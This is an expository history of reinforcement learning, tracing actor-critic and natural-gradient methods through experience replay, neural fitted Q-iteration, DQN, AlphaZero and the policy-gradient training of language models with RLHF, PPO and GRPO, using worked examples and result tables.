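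*f*(*s*, *a*) = *w*₁ ∂ln π(*a* | *s*)/∂θ₁ + *w*₂ ∂ln π(*a* | *s*)/∂θ₂ + …

The critic has one weight for each weight of the policy, and its features are the slopes from Williams's rule. If the critic's weights minimize the squared error between its estimate *f* and *Q*, the remaining errors are uncorrelated with these slopes. The policy gradient depends only on how *Q* correlates with the same slopes, so replacing *Q* with *f* leaves the gradient exactly unchanged, even if *f* is a poor estimate of *Q* overall.

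This *f* averages zero over the actions in each state, so it estimates the advantage *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. In the workshop example, the advantage is +1.4 for repairing the worn machine and −1.4 for running it. If the critic's values are right, the TD error equals the advantage on average. After a repair, for example, the error is −4 + 0.8 × 28 − 17 = 1.4. This largely explains why Barto, Sutton and Anderson's actor could learn from its critic's error in 1983. Anderson's later rule for the actor, which used δ(*a* − *p*), is REINFORCE with the TD error in place of the return minus a baseline.

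Sutton and colleagues proved that alternating between a fully trained critic and a small policy step reaches a point where the slope of the policy's performance is zero. In practice, the critic and the actor learn at the same time. Konda and Tsitsiklis (1999) analysed this case with the critic taking much larger steps than the actor, so that the critic can keep up with the changing policy. *On Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Konda and Tsitsiklis, 2003) gave a fuller analysis. With λ at 1, the slope of the average reward repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero. With a smaller λ, a bias remains, but choosing λ close enough to 1 makes it as small as desired.

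The critic in their analysis uses linear TD learning on the actor's own experience, which is close to the case that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy had proved safe. Actor-critic methods thus keep function approximation and bootstrapping but give up off-policy training. However, the policy may reach only a local maximum, and experience from an old policy no longer matches the policy the critic has to evaluate.

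Baird and Moore had tried to combine the two approaches differently in *Gradient Descent for General Reinforcement Learning*. Their method follows the slope of a single measure that mixes the policy's return with the error of the value function. Sutton and colleagues objected that improving this measure can make the policy worse. The method reaches a local maximum of the return only if the value error has zero weight, which reduces it to REINFORCE.

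### The natural gradient

Following the gradient can still be very slow. In 2001 Sham Kakade proposed the natural policy gradient, building on Shun-ichi Amari's work on neural networks. The ordinary gradient depends on how the designer happens to express the policy, because it treats equal changes in the weights as equal changes in the policy. Kakade's method instead measures how much the probabilities of the actions change. With a single weight, it divides the ordinary gradient by

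*F* = Σ *d*(*s*) Σ π(*a* | *s*) [∂ln π(*a* | *s*)/∂θ]².

With many weights, *F* is a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights, and the method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of *F*.

Suppose the probability of repairing a worn machine is again 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The table compares two owners who start with a worn machine, one who repairs half the time and one who hardly ever does.

| Probability of repair | Value of repairing minus running | Ordinary gradient | Natural gradient |
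|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.22 | 4.6 |

The second owner has more to gain from repairs, but the ordinary gradient is only about a tenth as large because changing θ hardly affects a probability already close to zero. The natural gradient removes this effect.

The natural gradient is also easy to obtain from a critic of the kind Sutton and colleagues described. The best weights *w* for the critic satisfy *Fw* = ∂*J*/∂θ, so *w* is the natural gradient. The learner can fit the critic and then move θ in the direction of *w*. Kakade also showed that this step moves the policy towards the actions with the highest values under the critic, as policy iteration does, but without switching to them abruptly.

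On Tetris, a computer game about arranging falling blocks, Kakade's method improved much faster than the ordinary gradient. Approximate policy iteration with similar features had reached a good policy and then got worse. But Tetris was weak evidence for gradient methods in general. In 2006 István Szita and András Lőrincz used a random search over the weights, without gradients or value functions, and scored almost a hundred times higher than earlier reinforcement-learning programs.

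### A walking robot and a helicopter

Policy methods suited robots because many robots have motors that accept a continuous range of positions or forces, and engineers often know roughly what a good controller looks like. Peters and Bagnell note in *Policy Gradient Methods* that this knowledge can be built directly into a policy, and that a policy often needs far fewer weights than a value function. Two projects published in 2004 used these advantages on real robots.

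Nate Kohl and Peter Stone, at the University of Texas at Austin, taught Sony's robot dog, Aibo, to walk faster. Twelve numbers described its gait, including the height and length of the path each foot followed. In each round, the program created 15 variants of the gait by randomly raising, lowering or keeping each number, and the robots timed themselves as they walked across a field. For each number, the program compared the average speeds of the variants with a higher, lower or unchanged value, and adjusted the gait accordingly.

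After about three hours and 1,000 crossings, the robots walked at 291 millimetres per second, and people had only needed to change the batteries. The team's hand-tuned gait had reached 245, and a rival team's learned gait had reached 270. The method estimated the slope by trying nearby policies and did not use the policy gradient theorem or a critic. This works for twelve numbers, but with thousands of network weights it would be hard to tell which random changes had helped.

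Learning to fly a real helicopter by trial and error would cause too many crashes, so Andrew Ng, then at Stanford, and colleagues at Berkeley searched for a good policy in simulation. They first had a human pilot fly a Yamaha R-50 helicopter, about 3.6 metres long, and used 339 seconds of the recorded flight to learn a model of how it responds to its controls. To compare policies fairly in simulation, they gave each one the same sequence of random disturbances, much as Pollack and Blair had used the same dice for both backgammon players.

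The learned policy kept the real helicopter hovering more steadily than the human pilot did, and the same approach later produced controllers for manoeuvres from model-helicopter competitions. In a separate project in 2004, Ng's group at Stanford taught a smaller helicopter to hover upside down. A human pilot took off and flipped it before the program took control.

Both projects improved their policies without learning a value function. The Aibos had to walk again to test each new set of gaits, while Ng's program could evaluate every policy it considered using the same few minutes of flight data.

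## Neural fitted Q-iteration and the mid-2000s, 1992 to 2012

Ordinary Q-learning is far more wasteful with data than Ng's helicopter program, because it discards each experience after one small correction. In the early 1990s researchers began to let the learner keep its experiences. By 2005 this had led to a training method with which neural networks could learn simulated control tasks from a few minutes of experience.

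### Replaying experience

Long-Ji Lin of Carnegie Mellon University found a simple way to reuse experience, which he called experience replay. The learner stores each experience as a state, an action, a reward and a next state, and later applies its learning rule to it again as if it had just happened. Lin introduced the method in a 1991 conference paper, *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, and gave a longer account in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (1992).

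Lin tested his agents in a simulated world of 25 by 25 cells with obstacles, 15 pieces of food and four enemies that tended to chase the agent at 80% of its speed. The agent started with 40 units of energy, spent one on each move and gained 15 from each piece of food. It received a reward of 0.4 for food and −1 for dying, and it could see only the area around it. Lin compared actor-critic and Q-learning agents, all of which used neural networks trained by backpropagation. After each game, the agents with replay also went through four to 12 earlier games, mostly recent ones. They replayed each game backwards, so that a reward at the end could affect the value estimates for earlier states in a single pass.

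Replay made both kinds of agent learn much faster, although the agents without it had largely caught up after 300 games. The best agent also replayed two games that Lin had played himself. In 8,000 new worlds, it collected an average of 12.1 of the 15 pieces of food, and it collected all 15 in 40% of the worlds.

Agents using replay also outperformed agents that learned a model of the world and planned with it, as Sutton's Dyna does. Lin argued that a store of experiences already serves as a model. If an action leads to a penalty 80% of the time, about 80% of its stored outcomes will be penalties, so the agent doesn't have to learn that probability separately.

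Replay was riskier with a network than with a table. Replaying a bad action changes only that action's entry in a table, but in a network it also changes the estimates for other states, and a long series of bad experiences can drag down the estimates of good actions. Lin's Q-learning agents therefore replayed an action only if their current policy had more than a 1% chance of choosing it. They did badly when they replayed everything.

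### From replay to regression

Lin's agents still changed their networks after every replayed experience, and each change altered the targets for the next experience. Fitted value iteration, the method that had diverged in Boyan and Moore's experiments, holds the targets fixed while it fits a formula to them. Gordon proved in *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming* that the method does not diverge with averaging formulas, but his version needed a model to compute the targets. *Stable Fitted Reinforcement Learning* (Gordon, 1995) then gave convergence results for two methods that approximate *Q*. In 2002, Dirk Ormoneit and Śaunak Sen published a version of fitted value iteration that learned from stored transitions.

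At the University of Liège, Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a general recipe called fitted Q-iteration. It works with any regression method, meaning any kind of supervised learning that predicts numbers. The learner has a fixed set of transitions (*s*, *a*, *r*, *s′*) and starts with *Q*₀ = 0 everywhere. In round *k* it computes a target for every transition,

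*y* = *r* + γ max over *a′* of *Q*ₖ₋₁(*s′*, *a′*),

and fits a new function *Q*ₖ to all the examples, with (*s*, *a*) as the input and *y* as the correct answer. Each round is therefore an ordinary supervised learning problem.

Suppose the owner of the workshop has stored four transitions. A good machine ran twice and wore out during one of the runs, a worn machine ran once, and the owner repaired a worn machine once. In the first round, the targets are the rewards. In the second, with γ at 0.8, the two runs of the good machine have targets of 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 18 and 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 11.6. A regression that minimizes squared error predicts their average, 14.8, which is the same value that value iteration gave after two sweeps. The owner does not need to estimate how often machines wear out, because the regression averages the targets from the stored runs.

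Ernst and colleagues used regression trees. A tree sorts inputs into groups by a series of tests, such as whether the speed is below 0.3, and predicts the average target of the examples in each group. Their best methods averaged 50 different trees. Since an average can't exceed the largest target, the estimates can't grow without limit, but they may still fluctuate if the trees change shape from round to round. Fixing the shapes after the first round guarantees convergence, but it made the policies worse.

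They tested this on a car-on-a-hill task like Boyan and Moore's. The program learned from 1,000 episodes of random driving, with 58,090 transitions in total, in which the car reached the top only 18 times. The score is the average discounted return from a range of starting states, with a reward of 1 for reaching the top and −1 for failing. The best possible score is 0.36.

| Regression method | 1,000 episodes | 300 episodes | 100 episodes |
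|---|---|---|---|
| Extra-Trees (partly random splits) | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Tree Bagging (each tree gets a random sample) | 0.30 | 0.24 | −0.09 |
| Random trees with fixed shapes | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Ordinary Q-learning with a grid scored at most 0.04 on the same 1,000 episodes. But it used each transition only once, and Ernst and colleagues pointed out that experience replay could have improved it. Fitted Q-iteration diverged when they replaced the trees with a 12-by-12 grid that interpolated between its points, so working in rounds does not by itself make learning stable.

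Their hardest task was to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal a kilometre away. The program learned from 1,000 random rides, all of which ended in a fall. The policy learned with Extra-Trees reached the goal in all 90 tests.

### How one update spoils distant estimates

Updating a neural network's estimate at one input can also change its estimates at distant inputs, a problem that regression trees largely avoid. A straight line shows the same effect. Suppose a formula estimates the value of a position *x* as *a* + *bx*. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, it correctly gives 10 at *x* = 10 and −10 at *x* = −10. A new experience then shows that the value at *x* = 10 should be 12. With a step size of 0.01, a gradient update adds 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 to *a* and 0.01 × 2 × 10 = 0.2 to *b*. The estimate at *x* = 10 rises to 12.02, close to the target, but the estimate at *x* = −10 falls to −11.98, even though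 there was no new experience at that position.

A line with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1.1 would give 12 at one end and −10 at the other. The learner finds this line if it fits the old and new values together. The formula could represent both values, but the single update used only one of them.

Adjusting a network's weights to improve its estimate for one state also changes its estimates for many others, and can make them worse. Bootstrapping adds to the damage, because a spoiled estimate becomes part of the targets for the states that lead to it. In *Neural Fitted Q Iteration* (2005), Martin Riedmiller, then at the University of Osnabrück, considered this the main reason why Q-learning with networks was slow and unreliable, often needing tens of thousands of episodes. But the same spreading also lets a network generalize from a few examples. Riedmiller wanted to keep this benefit and limit the damage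 by showing the network its old experiences every time it learned from new ones.

### Neural fitted Q-iteration

His method, neural fitted Q-iteration or NFQ, is fitted Q-iteration with a neural network as the regression method. Like many control engineers, Riedmiller minimized costs instead of maximizing rewards, so a minimum replaces the maximum. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Store every transition as a state, an action and a next state.
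2. Start with a network *Q*₀ that has random weights.
3. For each stored transition, use the current network to compute the target *c* + γ min over *a′* of *Q*ₖ(*s′*, *a′*), where *c* is the cost of the step.
4. Train a network on all these targets, in many passes through the whole set, until it fits them. This is *Q*ₖ₊₁.
5. Return to step 3. In harder tasks, first use the new network to control the system for an episode and add the new transitions to the store.

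The targets stay fixed throughout step 4, so Riedmiller could use Rprop, a fast training method he and Heinrich Braun had published in 1993. Ordinary gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to the slope of the error. Rprop uses only the sign of the slope and gives every weight its own step size, which grows while the sign stays the same and shrinks when it flips. The sign is reliable only if the slope is computed from all the examples, since the sign often differs from one example to the next. Rprop also needs almost no tuning.

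The stored transitions don't include costs, because the designer sets the cost of each transition and can change it later. In *NFQ2.0*, Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025) used a modern version of the method to collect 134 episodes of a real cart learning to swing up and balance a pole. They then reversed the task by assigning low costs to a pole that hung still. After 40 rounds of training on the old data, the program could bring a swinging pole to rest, although it had never practised this.

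NFQ has all three elements of the deadly triad and no convergence guarantee. In two of his three tasks, Riedmiller found it helpful to add artificial examples from the goal region with a target of 0, which kept the estimates there from drifting. He usually did not use discounting, and Lange and colleagues write that without it the method needed at least one such trick to keep the estimates from diverging.

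### Three simulated tasks

Riedmiller tested NFQ on three tasks, always using a network with two hidden layers of five units each. With three inputs, such a network has only 56 weights.

| Task | Steps of experience | Equivalent time on a real machine |
|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | about 1,200 (enough in all 50 runs) | 2 minutes |
| Drive a car up a hill | 2,777 on average | 2 minutes 19 seconds |
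| Balance a pole and hold the cart at the centre | 14,440 on average | 4 minutes 49 seconds |

In the first task, the training episodes began with the pole upright and continued with random pushes until it fell, after about six steps. A run counted as a success only if the learned policy kept the pole up for the full 300 seconds in every test. Out of 50 runs for each amount of training data, 23 succeeded with 50 episodes, 44 with 100, and all 50 with 200.

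In the second task, NFQ took about 300 episodes to find its best policies, which reached the top in 28.7 steps on average. Q-learning with a table of 125,000 entries needed 29.0 steps after 300,000 episodes.

The third task was harder than usual pole balancing because the cart also had to stay within 5 centimetres of the centre. The best learned controllers spent an average of 133 steps outside this target, compared with 402 for a linear controller that Riedmiller designed by hand. He chose it to be stable and stay within the force limits, so a better conventional design might have narrowed the gap.

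The training times don't include the time needed to find out which policies work. NFQ produces a new policy after every round, and the next policy may be worse than the last. In the third task, Riedmiller identified the successful policies by testing each one on 1,000 episodes of up to a minute each. On a real machine, testing a single policy that way could take almost 17 hours. Lange and colleagues recall that NFQ required a lot of tuning on real systems, and that people had to select the good controllers by hand.

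### Cars and soccer robots

NFQ nevertheless worked outside simulation. Riedmiller, Montemerlo and Dahlkamp (2007), in *Learning to drive a real car in 20 minutes*, used it to steer a full-sized robot car. Unlike Ng's helicopter, the car learned from data collected while driving, without a model or simulation.

Riedmiller's group also competed in RoboCup, an annual robot-soccer tournament. The group used batch learning with neural networks to train individual skills, including challenging an opponent for the ball in the simulation league and dribbling on real wheeled robots. These skills suited NFQ because each involved only a few measurements and a clear goal. Learning to play a whole match would have required far more inputs and assigning credit across much longer sequences of actions.

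Other groups adopted NFQ. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Neural Controllers for Dynamic Processes without Exploration* (2010), Steege, Hartmann and colleagues trained controllers on existing data plus artificial examples to avoid expensive experiments on the running process.

### Learning from camera images

In all these tasks, people had chosen the network's inputs, such as the angle of a pole. A camera image has thousands of pixels, and no single pixel shows where a car is. In 2010 Sascha Lange and Riedmiller added a second network to extract this kind of information from images, and called the combination deep fitted Q-iteration.

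The second network is an autoencoder, trained with backpropagation to reproduce its input. It has as many outputs as inputs and a very narrow layer in the middle. Everything has to pass through that layer, so the few numbers there become a compressed description of the image. Fitted Q-iteration then uses those numbers as the state. The autoencoder doesn't need rewards, so it can learn from every image the camera takes.

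Their best-known demonstration used a toy slot car, which is controlled only by its speed and flies off the track if it takes a bend too fast. In 2008 the group had used NFQ to train a controller that received the car's position as an input, whereas the new system had to work out the position from camera images. On his web page *data efficient rl*, Riedmiller describes the new system as one of the first deep reinforcement-learning agents to learn on a real system. In a 2012 paper, Lange, Riedmiller and Arne Voigtländer reported that even an experienced human player could hardly beat it.

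This design has a weakness, because the autoencoder is trained to reproduce the image regardless of which details matter for the task. A small ball might cover ten pixels out of 4,000, so leaving it out would add very little to the error, even though it might be the only thing a player needs to see. A slot car is an easier case, since almost nothing else in the image moves.

### Least-squares policy iteration

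The main alternative to these methods was least-squares policy iteration (LSPI), which Michail Lagoudakis and Ronald Parr published in 2003. It uses no neural network and estimates *Q* as a weighted sum of features that the designer chooses. Like NFQ, it reuses a fixed set of transitions, but it follows Howard's policy iteration instead of value iteration.

To evaluate a policy π, LSPI looks for weights that satisfy one equation for each feature *f*:

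Σ *f*(*s*, *a*) [*r* + γ*Q*(*s′*, π(*s′*)) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)] = 0,

where the sum runs over all stored transitions. The square bracket is a TD error, so the errors must cancel when each counts in proportion to the feature. Since *Q* is a weighted sum, these are linear equations, and a computer can solve them directly. LSPI then switches to the actions with the highest *Q* and solves the equations again with the same data. If the owner of the workshop uses the four stored transitions and a separate feature for each state and action, LSPI repeats the steps of policy iteration exactly. It first finds values of 23.3 and 10 for the policy of never repairing, and then 30 and 20.

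Solving the equations directly removes the step size and one source of divergence. In the example of two states with values *w* and 2*w*, repeated updates made *w* grow without limit. LSPI's equation for the same transition is 0.9 × 2*w* − *w* = 0, and its only solution, *w* = 0, is correct. The policy can still switch back and forth between rounds, and the computation needed to solve the equations grows with the cube of the number of features.

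Riedmiller used the same pole task as Lagoudakis and Parr, who had reported that LSPI balanced the pole for an average of 285 out of 300 seconds after 1,000 episodes. Q-learning with experience replay and a linear formula had reached about 300 seconds after 750. NFQ needed only 200 episodes, but Riedmiller took the other figures from their paper, which measured average balancing time rather than the share of perfect policies. On the bicycle task, Ernst and colleagues judged that LSPI and their trees needed about the same number of episodes, but said a strict comparison was very difficult because LSPI's results depended strongly on the choice of features.

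### Was there a turn to neural networks?

There is some evidence for dating the field's turn to neural networks to the mid-2000s. NFQ appeared in 2005, and one of its descendants became famous eight years later. Besides the groups that used NFQ, a team at Siemens and Osnabrück developed a separate neural method. *The Recurrent Control Neural Network* (Schaefer, Udluft and Zimmermann, 2007) used one network to model a system and added another to learn the policy. Lange and colleagues regard NFQ's success on real systems as necessary groundwork for later deep reinforcement learning, though two of the three worked at Google DeepMind when they wrote this, and one of them, Riedmiller, had invented NFQ.

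The evidence against a general turn to neural networks is stronger. Anderson had trained networks with hidden units on delayed reward in 1986, and Lin, Tesauro, and Crites and Barto all did so in the following decade. Networks were therefore not new to the field in 2005, and most researchers did not adopt them then. Ernst and colleagues compared trees with nearest neighbours and grids, while LSPI and the gradient-TD methods of 2009 used linear formulas. Linear methods remained standard in much of the field until 2013 because they had proofs and because it was hard to tell why a network had failed.

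In the mid-2000s, a few groups, many of them in Germany, changed how they trained their networks. They stored the data, kept the targets fixed during each round, and used an optimizer that worked on the whole data set. Faster computers made this practical. Each of Lin's experiments had taken two days on a workstation, while Riedmiller typically trained a new network for 300 passes in every round.

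Riedmiller's networks were smaller than Tesauro's and learned from thousands of transitions instead of millions. Except in the work on images, their inputs were a handful of measurements. The 2025 experiments by Lange and colleagues, in which the task was to swing up and balance a real pole, give some idea of how much the small networks held NFQ back. They kept the algorithm's main loop but used three hidden layers of 256, 256 and 100 units and a newer optimizer. They also kept training the same network instead of starting a fresh one in each round, as Riedmiller had. They then restored some of the old choices one at a time.

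| Version | Episodes until the best policy |
|---|---|
| Modern version | 93 on average in five runs |
| Two hidden layers of 20 units | 424 and 472 in two runs |
| A fresh network in each round | 413 in one run |

For about 200 episodes, the smaller network only spun the pole round and round. It eventually balanced the pole about as well as the larger network, so it could represent a good policy but took much longer to find it. Each comparison rests on one or two runs, and the fresh network also had fewer rounds of learning per episode. Together, though, the comparisons suggest that much of NFQ's early unreliability came from how people built and trained networks at the time, and less from the Q-learning rule. Some unreliability remains in the modern version, whose policies got noticeably worse after about 200 episodes in all five runs.

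Retraining on all stored transitions also takes longer as they accumulate. A run of 500 episodes, with up to 200,000 transitions, took Lange and colleagues about 16 hours, and the pole was moving for less than six of them. Learning from images requires far more data than that and larger networks. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), which Riedmiller co-authored, dropped the separate autoencoder and used a variant of Q-learning to train a single network to map raw pixels to action values.

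## Deep networks, from Atari games to language models, 2013 to 2026

The single network of 2013 came from DeepMind, a London company that Google bought the next year. Mnih and colleagues trained it on games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console, and called it a deep Q-network, or DQN. It combines Watkins's Q-learning update with Lin's experience replay, which stores past transitions. Like NFQ, it uses *r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) as the correct answer in a supervised learning problem. The new difficulty was the input, since an Atari screen has 210 by 160 pixels and can change 60 times a second.

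### From pixels to action values

DQN received the four most recent pictures together so that its input captured movement. The program first shrank each picture to 84 by 84 grey pixels, which still left 28,224 numbers across the four.

DQN handled these with a convolutional network. Each unit in a convolutional layer takes input from only a small patch of pixels, and units in different places share the same weights, so a pattern the network learns to detect in one corner can also be detected in the others. The first layer of the 2015 version has 32 such sets of weights, called filters. Each covers 8 by 8 pixels in all four pictures, for a total of 32 × 8 × 8 × 4 = 8,192 weights. An ordinary layer with the same number of units, each with its own weight for every pixel, would need about 361 million.

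Unlike Lange and Riedmiller's autoencoder, DQN learns its filters from the TD error, which backpropagation carries from the output to the first layer. A ball of ten pixels can therefore have a large effect on the weights if it affects the score. The network has one output for each of a game's 4 to 18 actions, so a single pass gives all the *Q* values needed to find the maximum.

Lin had replayed whole games backwards, but DQN drew 32 transitions at random for each update from the most recent million frames. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so learning from them in order would push the weights in one direction for a long time. Random draws also weaken a feedback loop. If moving left starts to look best, new experience comes mostly from the left of the screen, but the stored transitions still include experience from the right. An update on 32 transitions takes the same computation however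 many are stored, whereas NFQ retrained on all of them in each round.

The reward was the change in the score. During training, DeepMind replaced every gain with 1 and every loss with −1 so that one step size would suit all the games. As a result, DQN received the same reward for a large gain as for a small one. The table shows average scores after 10 million frames of training on each game.

| Game | Random play | Best earlier learning method | DQN | Expert human |
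|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

The earlier methods in the table used linear formulas and features that people had designed for Atari games. DQN beat them on every game, but it was far behind the human on the last three, which require long-term strategies.

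*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) reported results on 49 games with a larger network of about 1.7 million weights. The researchers trained a new network for each game on 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play. DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 games. It scored above 75% on 29 games, on a scale where 0% was random play and 100% was the score of a professional games tester who had practised each game for only about two hours. In Breakout, the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) describes how DQN learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind it.

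DQN failed at Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must get through a long series of moves before scoring at all. Random exploration rarely finds such a series, and without a reward the network has nothing to learn from. A network trained on one game also could not play another well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes.

### The target network

The 2015 version also changed how DQN computed its targets. In ordinary Q-learning with a network, an update that raises *Q*(*s*, *a*) often raises its own target too, because the next screen looks much the same. DeepMind therefore kept a second copy of the network with older weights θ⁻ and used the target

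*r* + γ max over *a′* of *Q*(*s′*, *a′*; θ⁻).

Every 10,000 updates, the program copied the current weights into this target network. The targets stayed fixed between copies, as they do within a round of NFQ.

In the earlier example of two states with values *w* and 2*w*, a target network slows divergence but does not prevent it when only the first state is updated. With γ at 0.9 and the target network's copy of *w* fixed at 10, the first state's target is 18. Updates then bring *w* up to 18 and no further, while ordinary updates would have passed 18 after eight steps. But the next copy raises the target to 32.4, and the one after that to 58.3. If the learner also trains on the second state, whose target is 0, the best fit to both targets is *w* = 3.6, and the values shrink. The target network gives the learner time to fit many states together before the targets move, but it does not guarantee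 convergence.

DeepMind tested replay and the target network by removing them. The lecture slides *DQN and Atari Games* (Parr, 2025) show the scores.

| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

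Replay raised scores more than the target network on four of the five games, and using both gave the best score on all five. Replacing the convolutional layers with a single linear layer caused a large drop on every game. These runs lasted only 10 million frames, and each figure is the best score from any point in training. DeepMind had tuned its settings on three of these games, and if it did so with both replay and the target network in place, the table may exaggerate how much each one matters.

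The maximum in the target also biased DQN's learning, because the highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) showed that DQN sometimes overestimated its action values substantially, even in games without randomness. The paper reduced this bias by using the current network to choose the next action and the target network to estimate its value, so that the same error is less likely to affect both the choice and the estimate.

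A target network delays the effect of new information on the targets. In *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), copying the weights a tenth as often lowered DQN's average result on a set of simplified Atari games from 0.292 to 0.226. An Atari agent developed after DQN did much worse when its designers switched it to targets from a target network and removed another safeguard, and *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) attributes this mainly to the delay. Parr finds that surprisingly little changed between TD-Gammon and DQN, yet after years of frustration with hard problems, researchers now wanted to apply reinforcement learning to everything.

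### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, joined self-play and value learning to a deep search. One network imitated expert moves and then improved through self-play with a policy gradient, and another learned to predict the winner. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, presented AlphaZero, which used no human games. Its single network gives a probability *p*(*a*) for each move and a prediction *v* of the result. A search guided by both tries out many continuations, and training then reduces the error

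(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *m*(*a*) ln *p*(*a*),

where *z* is the final result and *m*(*a*) is the probability that the search gave to move *a*. (A further term discourages large weights.) The network thus learns to choose at once what the search found by looking ahead, much as Samuel wanted a glance at the board to replace looking ahead. The search plays the part of the improvement step in Howard's policy iteration. Because *v* learns from final results, AlphaZero does not bootstrap from its own later predictions as TD-Gammon did. In 100 games against the chess program Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, while examining 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. It had passed Stockfish's level after four hours of training, but with 5,000 specialized processors generating the games.

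### An answer as an action

AlphaGo's policy gradient applied Williams's rule to moves, and the same rule became far more widely used in training language models. A language model is a neural network that, given the text so far, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first train it by supervised learning to predict the next token in human-written text.

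For reinforcement learning, the model is the policy, the state is the question plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The reward usually comes only after the last one. Nothing happens between tokens except that the text gets longer, so *Back to Basics* (2024) argues for treating a whole answer *y* to a question *x* as a single action. With a reward *R* and a baseline *b*, the update is

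Δθ = α(*R* − *b*) Σ ∂ln π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)/∂θ,

which is REINFORCE for whole episodes, with one term for each token. Suppose an answer has three tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. If the reward is above the baseline, all three become more likely. The slope for each token's own score in the output layer is 1 − *p*, or 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, so the least certain choice gets the largest push.

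Williams had called this method generally very slow, but his networks started from random weights. A language model trained on human text often gives fairly good answers before it receives any reward, so the method can reinforce those answers from the start.

### Learning from human preferences

No formula can score a summary or a piece of advice, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. Paul Christiano and colleagues used such choices in 2017 to train simulated robots and Atari players. With language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, has two stages. In the first, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *R* such that

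the probability that people prefer A to B = 1/(1 + e^(−(*R*_A − *R*_B))).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. In the second stage, the language model answers new questions and receives the reward model's scores as its rewards, so nobody has to judge each answer.

A reward model can be wrong about answers unlike those people compared, and a policy that maximizes its score may find exactly those answers. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, usually of the form

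β ln[π(*y* | *x*)/π_ref(*y* | *x*)],

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. If training has made an answer ten times as likely, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 points of reward. The average of this penalty is a measure of how far the policy has moved, called the KL divergence.

The usual algorithm for the second stage was proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI had published in 2017. PPO is an actor-critic method. Its critic predicts the reward from an unfinished answer and so supplies the baseline. PPO also limits how far each update can go. If ρ is a token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and *A* is its advantage, PPO maximizes

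min[ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*],

where "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once it is 20% more likely than before. The learner can then safely use each batch of answers more than once.

However, *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on mobile networks, notes that the critic is about as large as the language model and can greatly increase the memory needed for training. *Back to Basics* reported that simpler versions of REINFORCE, without a critic, did better than PPO at learning from human preferences.

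### The average of a group

The most influential replacement for the critic came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to the same question and compares each with the group. If the answers earn rewards *r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*_G, the advantage of answer *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean)/(standard deviation),

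with both the mean and the standard deviation taken over the group. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping. In mathematics, the reward can simply be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. With eight answers, the advantages are as follows.

| Correct answers | Mean | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
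| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

A model learns nothing from a question it always gets right or always gets wrong. This is one reason developers often generate many more answers per question with GRPO than with PPO, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes.

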